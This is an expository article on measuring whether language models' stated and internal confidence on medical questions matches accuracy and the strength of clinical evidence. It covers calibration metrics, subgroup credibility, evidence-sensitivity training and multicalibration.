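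Another argument is that most reported differences between groups have little support. In 1988, the ISIS-2 trial showed that aspirin reduced deaths among more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. In 2017, Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 117 claims of subgroup differences from 64 trials and found that statistical tests supported only 46. Later studies had tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none succeeded.

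Five failures are a small sample, and they came from groups that researchers had studied. They are weak evidence about pregnant women or very frail people, who were rarely included in the trials. There are also specific reasons to expect these groups to differ.

Pregnancy changes both how the body handles drugs and how drugs act on the body, according to *Including pregnant and breastfeeding women in clinical trials*. For example, the body clears the epilepsy drug lamotrigine much faster during pregnancy, so a dose that used to prevent seizures can become too low. The same drug may work in pregnancy, but a trial in other adults would not show the right dose. According to Shankar and colleagues, the lack of data leads some pregnant women to stop treatment and others to take doses that are too low or too high.

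Frailty can also change the balance between benefit and harm. Older kidneys remove many drugs more slowly, and a dizzy spell that a 55-year-old would barely notice can make an 84-year-old fall and break a hip. A frail person may die of something else before a preventive drug has time to help.

Even when a treatment cuts risk by the same proportion in two groups, it helps more people in the group that starts at higher risk. The stroke drug cuts risk by a quarter, which prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 people aged 55. If the pregnant woman's risk is 2 in 1,000, the same cut would prevent one stroke for every 2,000 women like her. A rare side effect could easily outweigh that benefit.

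Trial findings about harms apply to other groups less reliably than findings about benefits. A trial in adults who are not pregnant can't show whether a drug damages a fetus. Carbamazepine, another epilepsy drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant that is common in parts of Southeast Asia and rare in Europe. A trial in Europe could have measured the drug's benefit correctly and missed this danger. Ancestry is only a rough guide to who carries the variant, and Lovell and colleagues warn against treating ethnicity itself as a biological cause of differences in health.

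When GRADE raters judge indirectness, they apply trial results to other groups unless they have a strong reason to expect a substantially different effect. For a Black 55-year-old, they would probably leave the stroke drug's rating at high, even though few Black people took part in the trials. For the 84-year-old, raters could reasonably disagree about whether to lower it. For the pregnant woman, they might lower the certainty about strokes by one or two levels, and they would have no human evidence about harm to the baby.

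A model's confidence should therefore not fall in simple proportion as a group's enrolment falls. Black patients had the lowest enrolment ratio in the cancer trials, but without a reason to expect a different effect, the low ratio is mainly a reason to collect more data and look harder for harms. A tester who used enrolment ratios in place of certainty ratings would wrongly reward a model for doubting that established treatments work in Black patients.

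### When is a difference between groups believable?

Suppose the stroke drug's researchers announce that it works in men but not in women, when both groups started with the same risk. The drug prevented 12 strokes per 1,000 men, with an interval from 7 to 17. It prevented 4 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 12 fewer strokes to 4 more. The announcement sounds reasonable because only the result for men is clearly a benefit.

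The right comparison is between the two results, using what statisticians call a test for interaction. The results differ by 8 strokes per 1,000, with an interval from about 1 in the opposite direction to 17. If the drug worked equally well in men and women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

Raters can judge such claims with ICEMAN, the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses, which a group of research methodologists published in 2020. For a single trial, it has five main questions:

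- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference before they saw the results?
- Does earlier evidence support the difference?
- Does a test for interaction make chance an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number they tested?
- If they divided people by a measurement such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

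Each answer raises or lowers the credibility of the claim, which the rater then scores overall from very low to high. One clearly bad answer usually limits the rating to moderate, and two limit it to low. The claim about women does badly on the question about chance, because under ICEMAN any probability above 5% is a sign that chance is a very likely explanation. If the researchers also had not predicted the difference, the claim would have low credibility at best. It would be sensible to give men and women the same overall estimate.

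ICEMAN includes additional questions for reviews of several trials. The most important is whether groups are compared within trials or between them. If one trial enrolled only men and another only women, the results might differ because of the dose, the hospitals or the length of the study. A trial that enrolled both avoids this problem. The problem is especially hard to avoid in pregnancy research, because nearly all the trials that include pregnant people exclude everyone else.

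A model should give the two groups different answers if the difference between them is credible, but otherwise doing so would present a chance result as knowledge about a group.

A low ICEMAN rating still does not show that a treatment works equally well in both groups, because most trials are too small to detect a difference. When researchers split a trial into two equal halves, each half's result has twice the variance of the overall result, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. A trial just large enough to detect a treatment's overall effect would therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size between the halves, and 16 times as many to detect a difference half that size. It would need even more if one group were much smaller than the other, as the group of Black participants was in the cancer trials.

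## How is a model's confidence measured, and does it match accuracy on medical questions?

A tester has to measure a model's confidence before comparing it with the strength of the evidence. Researchers measure confidence in four main ways, which can give different results for the same answer. Most medical studies have used exam questions, because an official answer key shows which of the model's answers are right.

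### Four ways to read confidence

Suppose a tester asks a model about the invented stroke drug: "Does this drug lower the risk of stroke in people over 80?"

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to give a number, such as 90%, with its answer. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. But the model generates the number as it generates any other text, so the number may not match the chance that the answer is right. The wording of the prompt can also change the number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found that models reported higher confidence when the prompt began with criticism, praise or irrelevant text.

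A tester can also look at the probabilities behind the answer. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the tester allows only "yes" or "no", the model might give "yes" a probability of 70%. Some companies don't release these probabilities. The method also works best with short, fixed answers. In free text, a model might divide its probability between "lowers" and "reduces", which would look like doubt although the two words mean the same thing. If a model reasons at length before answering, its reasoning may already have made "yes" almost certain by the time it writes the word.

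The third method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten state that the drug lowers the risk and two state that it makes no difference, the agreement is 80%. Semantic entropy is a more general measure of the same thing. The tester groups answers that have the same meaning, usually with the help of a second model, and calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups. In this example, the entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or 0.72. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and an even split between two meanings would score 1. (Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it.) Repeating the question takes a lot of computation, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the training text wrongly describes the drug as effective at every age, the model may repeat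 that in all ten answers.

Finally, a person or a second model can compare the answer's wording, such as "may lower the risk", with GRADE's example sentences. Of these measures, wording is the closest to what a patient would see. But the raters have to agree on what the words mean and separate doubt about the drug from routine advice to see a doctor.

Models don't use these words very reliably either. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. Each prediction had a known probability and amount of data behind it, and the models described both by choosing from fixed lists of seven phrases. They usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction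 was than how likely the event was. Giving them the two figures directly did not solve the problem.

For the 84-year-old's question, the tester now has 90%, 70%, 80% and "may". Each is a valid reading, because each method measures something different. Zhang and colleagues compared the first two methods, stated confidence and token probability, in 30 openly available models on eight sets of questions with fixed answers. The average correlation between them was only 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, partly because many models, especially those trained to follow instructions, gave nearly every answer a high score. Zhang and colleagues don't treat token probability as the true confidence, since it can also fail to match accuracy.

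### Three scores for comparing confidence with accuracy

Suppose a model answers ten exam questions, gets six right and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is the best possible score. The tester groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers. If two groups each have half the answers and their gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.15.

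The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model answers five questions at 90% confidence and gets four right, then answers five at 60% and gets two right. At 90%, each right answer adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the average over the ten answers is 0.225. A model that always stated 50% would score 0.25.

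AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71. Confidence scores assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

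A second model gives the same ten answers but always states 60% confidence. Its ECE is a perfect 0, because it is right 60% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for the four wrong answers as for the six right ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. A study that reported only ECE would rank the second model higher.

### Results on medical questions

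The models of 2024 reported high confidence even when they were often wrong. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, gave 48 models 300 questions from an American self-assessment exam for specialists in digestive diseases. The models' average confidence ranged from about 8 to 9.6 out of 10, while their accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%. No model had an AUROC above 0.63, and only five had a Brier score below 0.25. For six models, the researchers also compared results by question difficulty, measured by how many human candidates had answered correctly. As questions got harder, accuracy fell but confidence hardly changed. The researchers had removed the images that accompanied 138 of the questions, which may have lowered accuracy, but a missing image is also a good reason to be less confident.

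Newer models have much smaller calibration errors. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 had an ECE of 0.094, although it was more accurate than Claude, and the older GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127.

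Some of this improvement may reflect higher accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence is badly overconfident if half its answers are right, but almost perfectly calibrated if nine in ten are. The six models answered between 85% and 91% of questions correctly. Boie and colleagues' two main measures, accuracy and ECE, don't show how well confidence separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

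A harder test of some of the same models suggests that high accuracy explains much of their low calibration error on the exam questions. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, had the models choose diagnoses for 94 quiz cases based on medical images. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had answered 89% of the exam questions correctly, got 49% of these cases right on its first attempt, and its ECE was 0.34. GPT-5's accuracy was 67%, compared with 91% on the exam questions, and its ECE was 0.18. The two studies asked for confidence in different ways, and 94 cases is a small sample. Still, the much larger calibration errors suggest that the models did not lower their confidence enough on the harder questions.

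Calibration also differed between specialties. Averaged across the six models in Boie and colleagues' study, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of any single figure. The study grouped these results by specialty rather than by patient group, so they are far from a test of multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups.

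ECE counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so a model that got every question right while stating 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply that at least one recommendation in ten is "confidently wrong", which is how Boie and colleagues interpret it.

Token probabilities and repeated answers often identify mistakes better than stated confidence does. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They left out Claude and Gemini, whose token probabilities were not available. AUROC ranged from about 0.5 for the smallest model to about 0.7 for GPT-4o with stated confidence, and from 0.71 to 0.87 with token probability.

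Token probability would help a doctor decide which answers to check. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. Stated confidence separated the answers less well, with 95% right above its cut-off and 79% below. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same questions, which makes both methods look better than they would on new questions. Token probability was also much worse at separating small models' right and wrong answers on an exam from mainland China, where its AUROC fell below 0.6 for two of the models.

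Han and colleagues asked newer models about each ultrasound case 20 times. They compared three measures of confidence: the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of answers that agreed, and an answer's share multiplied by its average stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
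| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini's stated confidence was barely better than guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but when it was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers varied more when it was wrong. A doctor who saw only the stated confidence would have missed that. For the other three models, the two methods differed by less than the margin of error (about ±0.1), so repeating the question does not reliably improve on stated confidence for every model.

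Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The task was to match three short texts to their writers' ages, so the result is very weak evidence about medicine.

### Does confidence fall when information is missing?

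A model could be well calibrated on complete questions but still be too confident when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 questions from the same Indian exams.

In their first experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Even the strongest warning hardly changed the models' average confidence, which went from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. The questions themselves were unchanged, and the models answered them about as accurately as before, so the steady confidence was arguably appropriate, although the researchers regard it as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

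In the second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5's average confidence was 69%, lower than on the original questions. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

These are poor results for exam questions with no correct option, but they reveal little about how a model responds to missing evidence, because the questions still included all the patient's symptoms and test results. If a question describes a clear case of appendicitis but omits appendicitis from the options, it still gives enough information for the diagnosis. To test the response to missing information, a researcher would have to remove something the diagnosis depends on, such as the location of the pain. To test the response to missing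 research, the researcher would have to ask about a treatment or group that has been studied little.

### A model that always states 90%

Stated confidence has a more basic problem, which statisticians call range restriction. If a model rates its confidence at 90 for every answer, that rating can't correlate with accuracy or the certainty of the evidence, because it never varies.

Some models give almost every answer the same confidence. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Its average confidence was 90.0 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

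Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, found the same pattern in 12,000 answers to simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence score of 10. GPT-4o mini gave a 9 to 84% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71%. The correlation between confidence and answer quality was at most 0.124.

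When the 84-year-old sees the same 90% that the 55-year-old saw, the model's stated confidence has failed to track the evidence, whatever the cause. But the model's token probabilities or repeated answers might still differ between the two patients, as Gemini 3 Pro's repeated answers differed between right and wrong diagnoses. A tester should therefore check how widely the stated scores vary before concluding that nothing in the model responds to the evidence.

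The way a tester asks for confidence scores can widen the range of scores a model gives. Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores bunched together when the example answers in a prompt all had the same confidence score. Examples with slightly different scores worked better. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, they collected 16 answers to each question and weighted them by stated confidence. Weighting by scores from 0 to 10 gave an accuracy of 78%, compared with 75% for three verbal labels and 73% for an unweighted majority vote.

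But more varied scores aren't necessarily better calibrated. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the stated confidence of models with more varied scores correlated better with token probability but differed from it more on average. A model might rank its answers sensibly by confidence and still be far too confident about all of them.

### Why exam questions can't settle the matter

Even perfect results on a medical exam would not show that a model's confidence follows the evidence. Examiners need one answer they can defend for each question, so they tend to leave out the questions a model ought to be unsure about, those where the research is thin or experts disagree.

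A hard exam question can have very strong evidence behind it. A student may not remember how often a colonoscopy perforates the bowel, although the database study of 97,000 people answered that question with high certainty. If a model were less confident on harder questions, its confidence would reflect how likely it is to answer correctly, which is useful but different from reflecting how strong the evidence is.

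Exam questions about weak evidence usually still have a firm answer. An examiner could ask what the USPSTF's 2022 guideline concludes about statins for a healthy 80-year-old, and a model should be very confident that the answer is "insufficient evidence". The result would not show how confidently the model would tell an 80-year-old that a statin will help. The official answer may also be a treatment that guidelines recommend on low-certainty evidence. A model can then assign 95% confidence to that answer, even though the evidence is too weak to justify 95% confidence that the treatment works.

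Tests that use written answers avoid some of these limits. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, scores answers to health questions against criteria specific to each case, and one of its themes is "responding under uncertainty". It can therefore give credit for expressing doubt when doubt is warranted, which an exam with one correct option can't.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) draws on HealthBench and on methods for assessing medical students. One part of the rubric scores how well an answer expresses uncertainty, from 1 to 5. False certainty about an ambiguous case gets a 1. A general hedge such as "please consult a doctor" gets a 2 because it doesn't address the particular uncertainty. An answer gets a 3 if it names the source of the doubt, and a 4 if its confidence is in proportion to the available evidence. To get a 5, it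 must also clearly separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, explain the main sources of doubt and, where relevant, suggest how to reduce that doubt.

This would distinguish useful caution from constant hedging that gives the 84-year-old no information. But the rubric mainly covers evidence from the patient's own case, such as a missing chest X-ray, rather than the certainty of published research. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores. They also point out that a judgement about one case can't establish calibration, which requires many cases with known outcomes.

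The same limit applies to evidence tracking. A high score for the answer to the 84-year-old would show that the answer was appropriately cautious, but a model that wrote "may" for every patient could get the same score.

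## Which statistics show whether confidence follows the evidence?

A tester needs many questions whose evidence differs in strength, and a statistic that gets worse when a model's confidence ignores the difference. Calibration is unsuitable because it can be perfect even when confidence ignores the difference. Suppose half of the questions rest on strong evidence and half on weak evidence, and a model gets 90% of the first half right and 50% of the second. If it always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. A second model that gives the same answers but states 90% confidence on the first half and 50% on the second is also perfectly calibrated, but a reader can tell from its confidence which answers are more likely to be right.

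The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, separates the two models. The first scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The second scores 0.09 on the strong half and 0.25 on the weak half, which averages 0.17. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the variation in outcomes among answers with the same confidence. Neither model has any calibration error, so the whole difference of 0.04 comes from the variation in outcomes.

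However, a better Brier score does not imply better calibration. A third model that stated 80% and 40% would be underconfident on every question and still score 0.18, which is better than the model that always states 70%. A model can also improve its score by using any sign that it may be wrong, such as the obscurity of a question, whether or not the research behind the question is weak.

### Confidence that changes with the information

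Li and colleagues designed a more direct test by giving a model the same problem several times with different information. They call each set of information an evidence state. They test whether the model's confidence is calibrated across all the states and whether it shows evidence sensitivity, which means that when new information changes the model's chance of answering correctly, its confidence changes by the same amount.

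Each evidence state for a medical case contained the patient's history and a different selection from the physical examination, imaging and other tests. The medical cases were 200 emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases and 209 cases based on US licensing exam questions. There were also 280 general-knowledge questions that took three steps to answer, with each step resting on one Wikipedia paragraph. Almost every state for these questions contained three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones as padding, so that a model could not estimate its chances of answering correctly from the number of paragraphs.

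A model's chance of success in each state was the share of its ten sampled answers that were correct. One case was a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The table gives the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and its confidence before and after Li and colleagues trained it.

| Information given | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
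|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The X-ray suggests a blockage but can't show the cause, while the biopsy establishes the diagnosis. Before training, the model was almost certain whichever test results it was given. After training, its confidence stayed near 50% until it was given the biopsy result.

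Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of any confidence score splits into two parts. The between-problem part is the squared gap between average confidence and average success on each problem. The within-problem part measures how poorly changes in confidence match changes in success from one state to another. It equals half the average squared difference between the two changes, taken over all ordered pairs of states.

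For the boy's case, the split works out as follows.

| Confidence | Between-problem error | Within-problem error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.255 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| After training | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

The average success rate was 60%, so a model that always stated 60% confidence would have no between-problem error. Its total error would be less than half that of the untrained model, even though it ignored every test result. Within-problem error can fall only if the model's confidence changes with the information.

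Their training method, SuffiCE, aims at both parts. Li and colleagues ask the model to read the available information and reply A if it is enough to answer correctly, or S if the model should seek more. The model's confidence, c, is the probability it assigns to A as opposed to S before it writes anything. They then adjust the model so that c approaches the measured success rate, p, by minimising −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c), which is lowest when c equals p.

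They tested SuffiCE on three Qwen models and the larger Kimi K2.6. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same probability before training, and raised AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by up to 0.16. They also calculated a change correlation, which is high when confidence rises most for the information that raises success most. Becoming equally more confident with every addition doesn't raise this correlation. These are the change correlations for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the Qwen models.

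| Source of confidence | Emergency admissions | Exam cases | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Probability of A before training | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Probability of A after training | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Training helped much more on the three-step questions than on the medical cases. Before training, the models tended to become more confident with every relevant paragraph. On questions where each step depends on the one before, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence averaged 71% when it had the first two paragraphs but not the third, although it answered only 6% of these questions correctly. After training, its average confidence with the same two paragraphs was 16%.

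The varied evidence states were necessary for this. When Li and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of steps on complete information only, its change correlation was lower on all three sets of problems. Training on the emergency admissions carried over only partly to the exam cases. The trained model ranked its chances of success on those cases better than the untrained model did, but it was still too confident, because success had been more common in the admissions.

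### From a patient's tests to published research

"Evidence" in this work means the information about one patient or one question, such as a biopsy that shows which disease this baby has, rather than trials that show whether a treatment works in a kind of patient. Even if the 84-year-old had a complete set of test results, the research on the stroke drug at that age would still consist of one small trial. A model trained with SuffiCE might therefore correctly flag when another scan is needed and still be overconfident about treatments that hardly anyone has studied.

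The design carries over to language models better than the results. A tester can hold the claim fixed, vary the strength of the evidence and check whether the model's confidence changes with it. The split into two parts also carries over, because a model can have the right average confidence about the stroke drug while being equally confident for a 55-year-old and an 84-year-old.

Confidence is harder to test against published research because a tester can delete a biopsy from a prompt but can't delete a trial from what a model learned in training. The tester has to compare groups or treatments that researchers have studied to different degrees. When nobody knows the right answer, the tester also has no success rate to compare confidence with and has to use certainty ratings instead.

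### Three measures of evidence tracking

Suppose a tester asks two models about eight claims, two at each GRADE level.

| Certainty of evidence | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 95%, 90% | 90%, 89% |
| Moderate | 90%, 80% | 89%, 87% |
| Low | 85%, 80% | 88%, 87% |
| Very low | 80%, 60% | 87%, 86% |

The easiest measure to interpret is the share of pairs of claims ordered correctly. The eight claims form 24 pairs with different ratings. Model A is more confident in the better-supported claim in 19 of these pairs, equally confident in both claims in 4, and less confident in the better-supported claim in 1. Counting each tie as half, it orders 21 of 24 pairs correctly, or 88%. A model that always stated the same confidence would score 50%.

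Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) ranks the evidence ratings and the confidence scores separately, then measures how closely the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Model A's rank correlation is 0.83. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses both this measure and the share of ordered pairs, with evidence graded on a four-level scale.

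The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the average change in confidence for each level of certainty. Model A's confidence rises by 7 percentage points per level. Model B ranks the claims in the same order, so its other two scores are identical to Model A's, but its confidence rises by only about 1 point per level. No patient would notice the difference between 87% and 88%, yet rank correlation alone would not distinguish the two models.

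The slope depends on a stronger assumption than the other measures do, because calculating it requires numbering the levels, usually from 1 to 4. This treats the step from very low to low as equal to the step from moderate to high, but GRADE doesn't define the steps as equal. Model A's average confidence rises by 12.5 points, then 2.5, then 7.5, so its slope of 7 points per level matches none of these steps. Reporting the average confidence at each level avoids this problem.

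Rank correlation and the share of pairs that the model's confidence puts in the right order assume only that a higher rating means stronger evidence. But both depend on the mix of claims. A pair rated high and very low counts the same as a pair rated high and moderate, so a test made mostly of extreme pairs is easier to pass. Such a test is also more trustworthy, because trained raters often disagree by one level.

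Ties limit rank correlation further, because a scale with four levels can't fully match a confidence score with dozens of values. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) sorted models' recommendations into four levels according to whether each one survived rewording and changes of context, then compared the levels with stated confidence. Across seven models, the highest possible correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.96, and the actual correlation from 0.22 to 0.64. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest maximum, with 78 of its 100 recommendations in the bottom level. These levels were based on the models' behaviour, not on research, but the same limit would apply to GRADE ratings. A tester who drew claims at random from Cochrane reviews, where only 7% of ratings are high, should report the maximum possible correlation.

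If a model's confidence hardly varies, its rank correlation may reflect differences too small to matter. In Lee's study of matching texts to writers' ages, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5, while other models averaged as low as 62. Lee concludes that stated confidence predicted which model had written an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. These measures should be calculated separately for each model, because a pooled correlation would mix differences between models with differences between claims.

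### Why no rating equals a percentage

GRADE's definitions give no basis for deciding that "moderate" means 75% and scoring models against that number. As *Acupuncture vs. Pharmacological Prophylaxis of Migraine* reproduces them, moderate certainty means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but might be substantially different, and low certainty means that it may be substantially different. Neither definition contains a number or specifies what counts as "close".

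The right percentage also depends on the claim, since the same evidence supports "the drug works" more strongly than "the drug works well". Two drugs can have the same moderate evidence rating even though one has a large estimated effect and the other a very small one, but the first drug is much more likely to work.

Researchers could try to calculate a percentage for each level of evidence by counting how often its findings hold up. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* did something similar, but it used three definitions of a stable estimate, and each gives its own percentage. Even a reliable percentage would measure how often estimates stay roughly the same, not how often treatments work.

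A rating of evidence strength also doesn't show whether the evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Suppose strong evidence shows that a drug does not prevent strokes. A tester who asked whether the drug works would record low confidence next to a high rating, and wrongly conclude that the model's confidence doesn't follow the evidence. The tested claim has to match the best estimate, which in this case means using "the drug does not prevent strokes".

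### Errors that cancel

Any of these statistics can look good for a whole set of questions even when the model fails for particular groups. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question, and a tester asks the same number of questions about each of four kinds of patient. The table shows how many answers are right.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
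| 65 and over | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people. But it is 10 points too confident about younger women and older men, and 10 points too cautious about younger men and older women. Checking only sex or only age would not reveal these errors.

Multicalibration requires calibration in every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. In each group, for every confidence level p, the fraction of answers with confidence p that are right must equal p. A tester would have to put "women under 65" and the other combinations on the list to catch the errors in the table.

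Exact equality is impossible with real data, so researchers allow some error. For each group, they square the gap at every confidence level and average the squares, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Under the usual definition, this average can be at most α divided by the group's share of all answers, where α is a tolerance the tester chooses, so smaller groups are allowed larger gaps. With α at 0.001, a group that makes up half the data can have a typical gap of about 4 percentage points, while a group that makes up 1% can have one of about 32. A model could satisfy the definition and still be badly miscalibrated about pregnant women if few of the questions were about them.

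Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found that calibration error can be small overall but large in a particular subgroup. They had two models write biographies of public figures, checked the claims automatically, and formed 77 subgroups from the people's characteristics, alone and in pairs. For Llama 2, ordinary calibration of one confidence score reduced the overall squared error to 0.00022, a typical gap of about 1.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In the worst subgroup, the squared error was 263 times larger, a gap of about 24 points. A method that took account of the subgroups cut that gap to about 8 points.

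### Correcting confidence one group at a time

Separate corrections for each group would conflict, because a person can belong to several groups. The standard algorithm, which Detommaso and colleagues applied to language models' confidence in 2024, makes one correction at a time:

1. Round every confidence score to a fixed set of values, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence value, compare the confidence with the share of answers that were right.
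3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap multiplied by its share of all answers.
4. Move the confidence of those answers to the share that were right.
5. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence. Of the 200 about people over 80, 60% are right. Of the 50 about people with kidney disease, 50% are right. Multiplying each group's share of the answers by the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy gives 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 for people over 80 and 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045 for people with kidney disease. The algorithm therefore corrects the answers about people over 80 first, although the gap is larger for kidney disease. It then has to recalculate, because some people over 80 have kidney disease and the confidence of the answers about them has changed. The first correction lowers the Brier score by 0.008. Every correction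 lowers the score, apart from small rounding effects, so the process must eventually stop.

The guarantee holds for the data used to make the corrections, and the algorithm can overfit by correcting small combinations whose gaps are due to chance. In Detommaso and colleagues' tests on a broad set of exam questions, the basic version had an average Brier score of 0.252, worse than the 0.230 from ordinary calibration without groups. The score fell to 0.225 when they used larger sets of answers for each correction and stopped as soon as the next set was too small or results on separate data no longer improved. The benefit was much clearer within subjects. For medicine, ordinary calibration reduced the squared calibration error only from 0.062 to 0.055, while the improved algorithm reduced it to 0.006. The models in these tests are now far out of date, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

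Someone still has to choose the groups. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write that companies have made little use of multicalibration partly because practitioners often struggle to do this. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or checks a step.

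Grouping answers by the model's reasoning revealed errors that calibration by topic had missed. Among answers about computer security with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so overconfidence in the first almost cancelled out underconfidence in the second. Across four sets of general questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with using topics alone.

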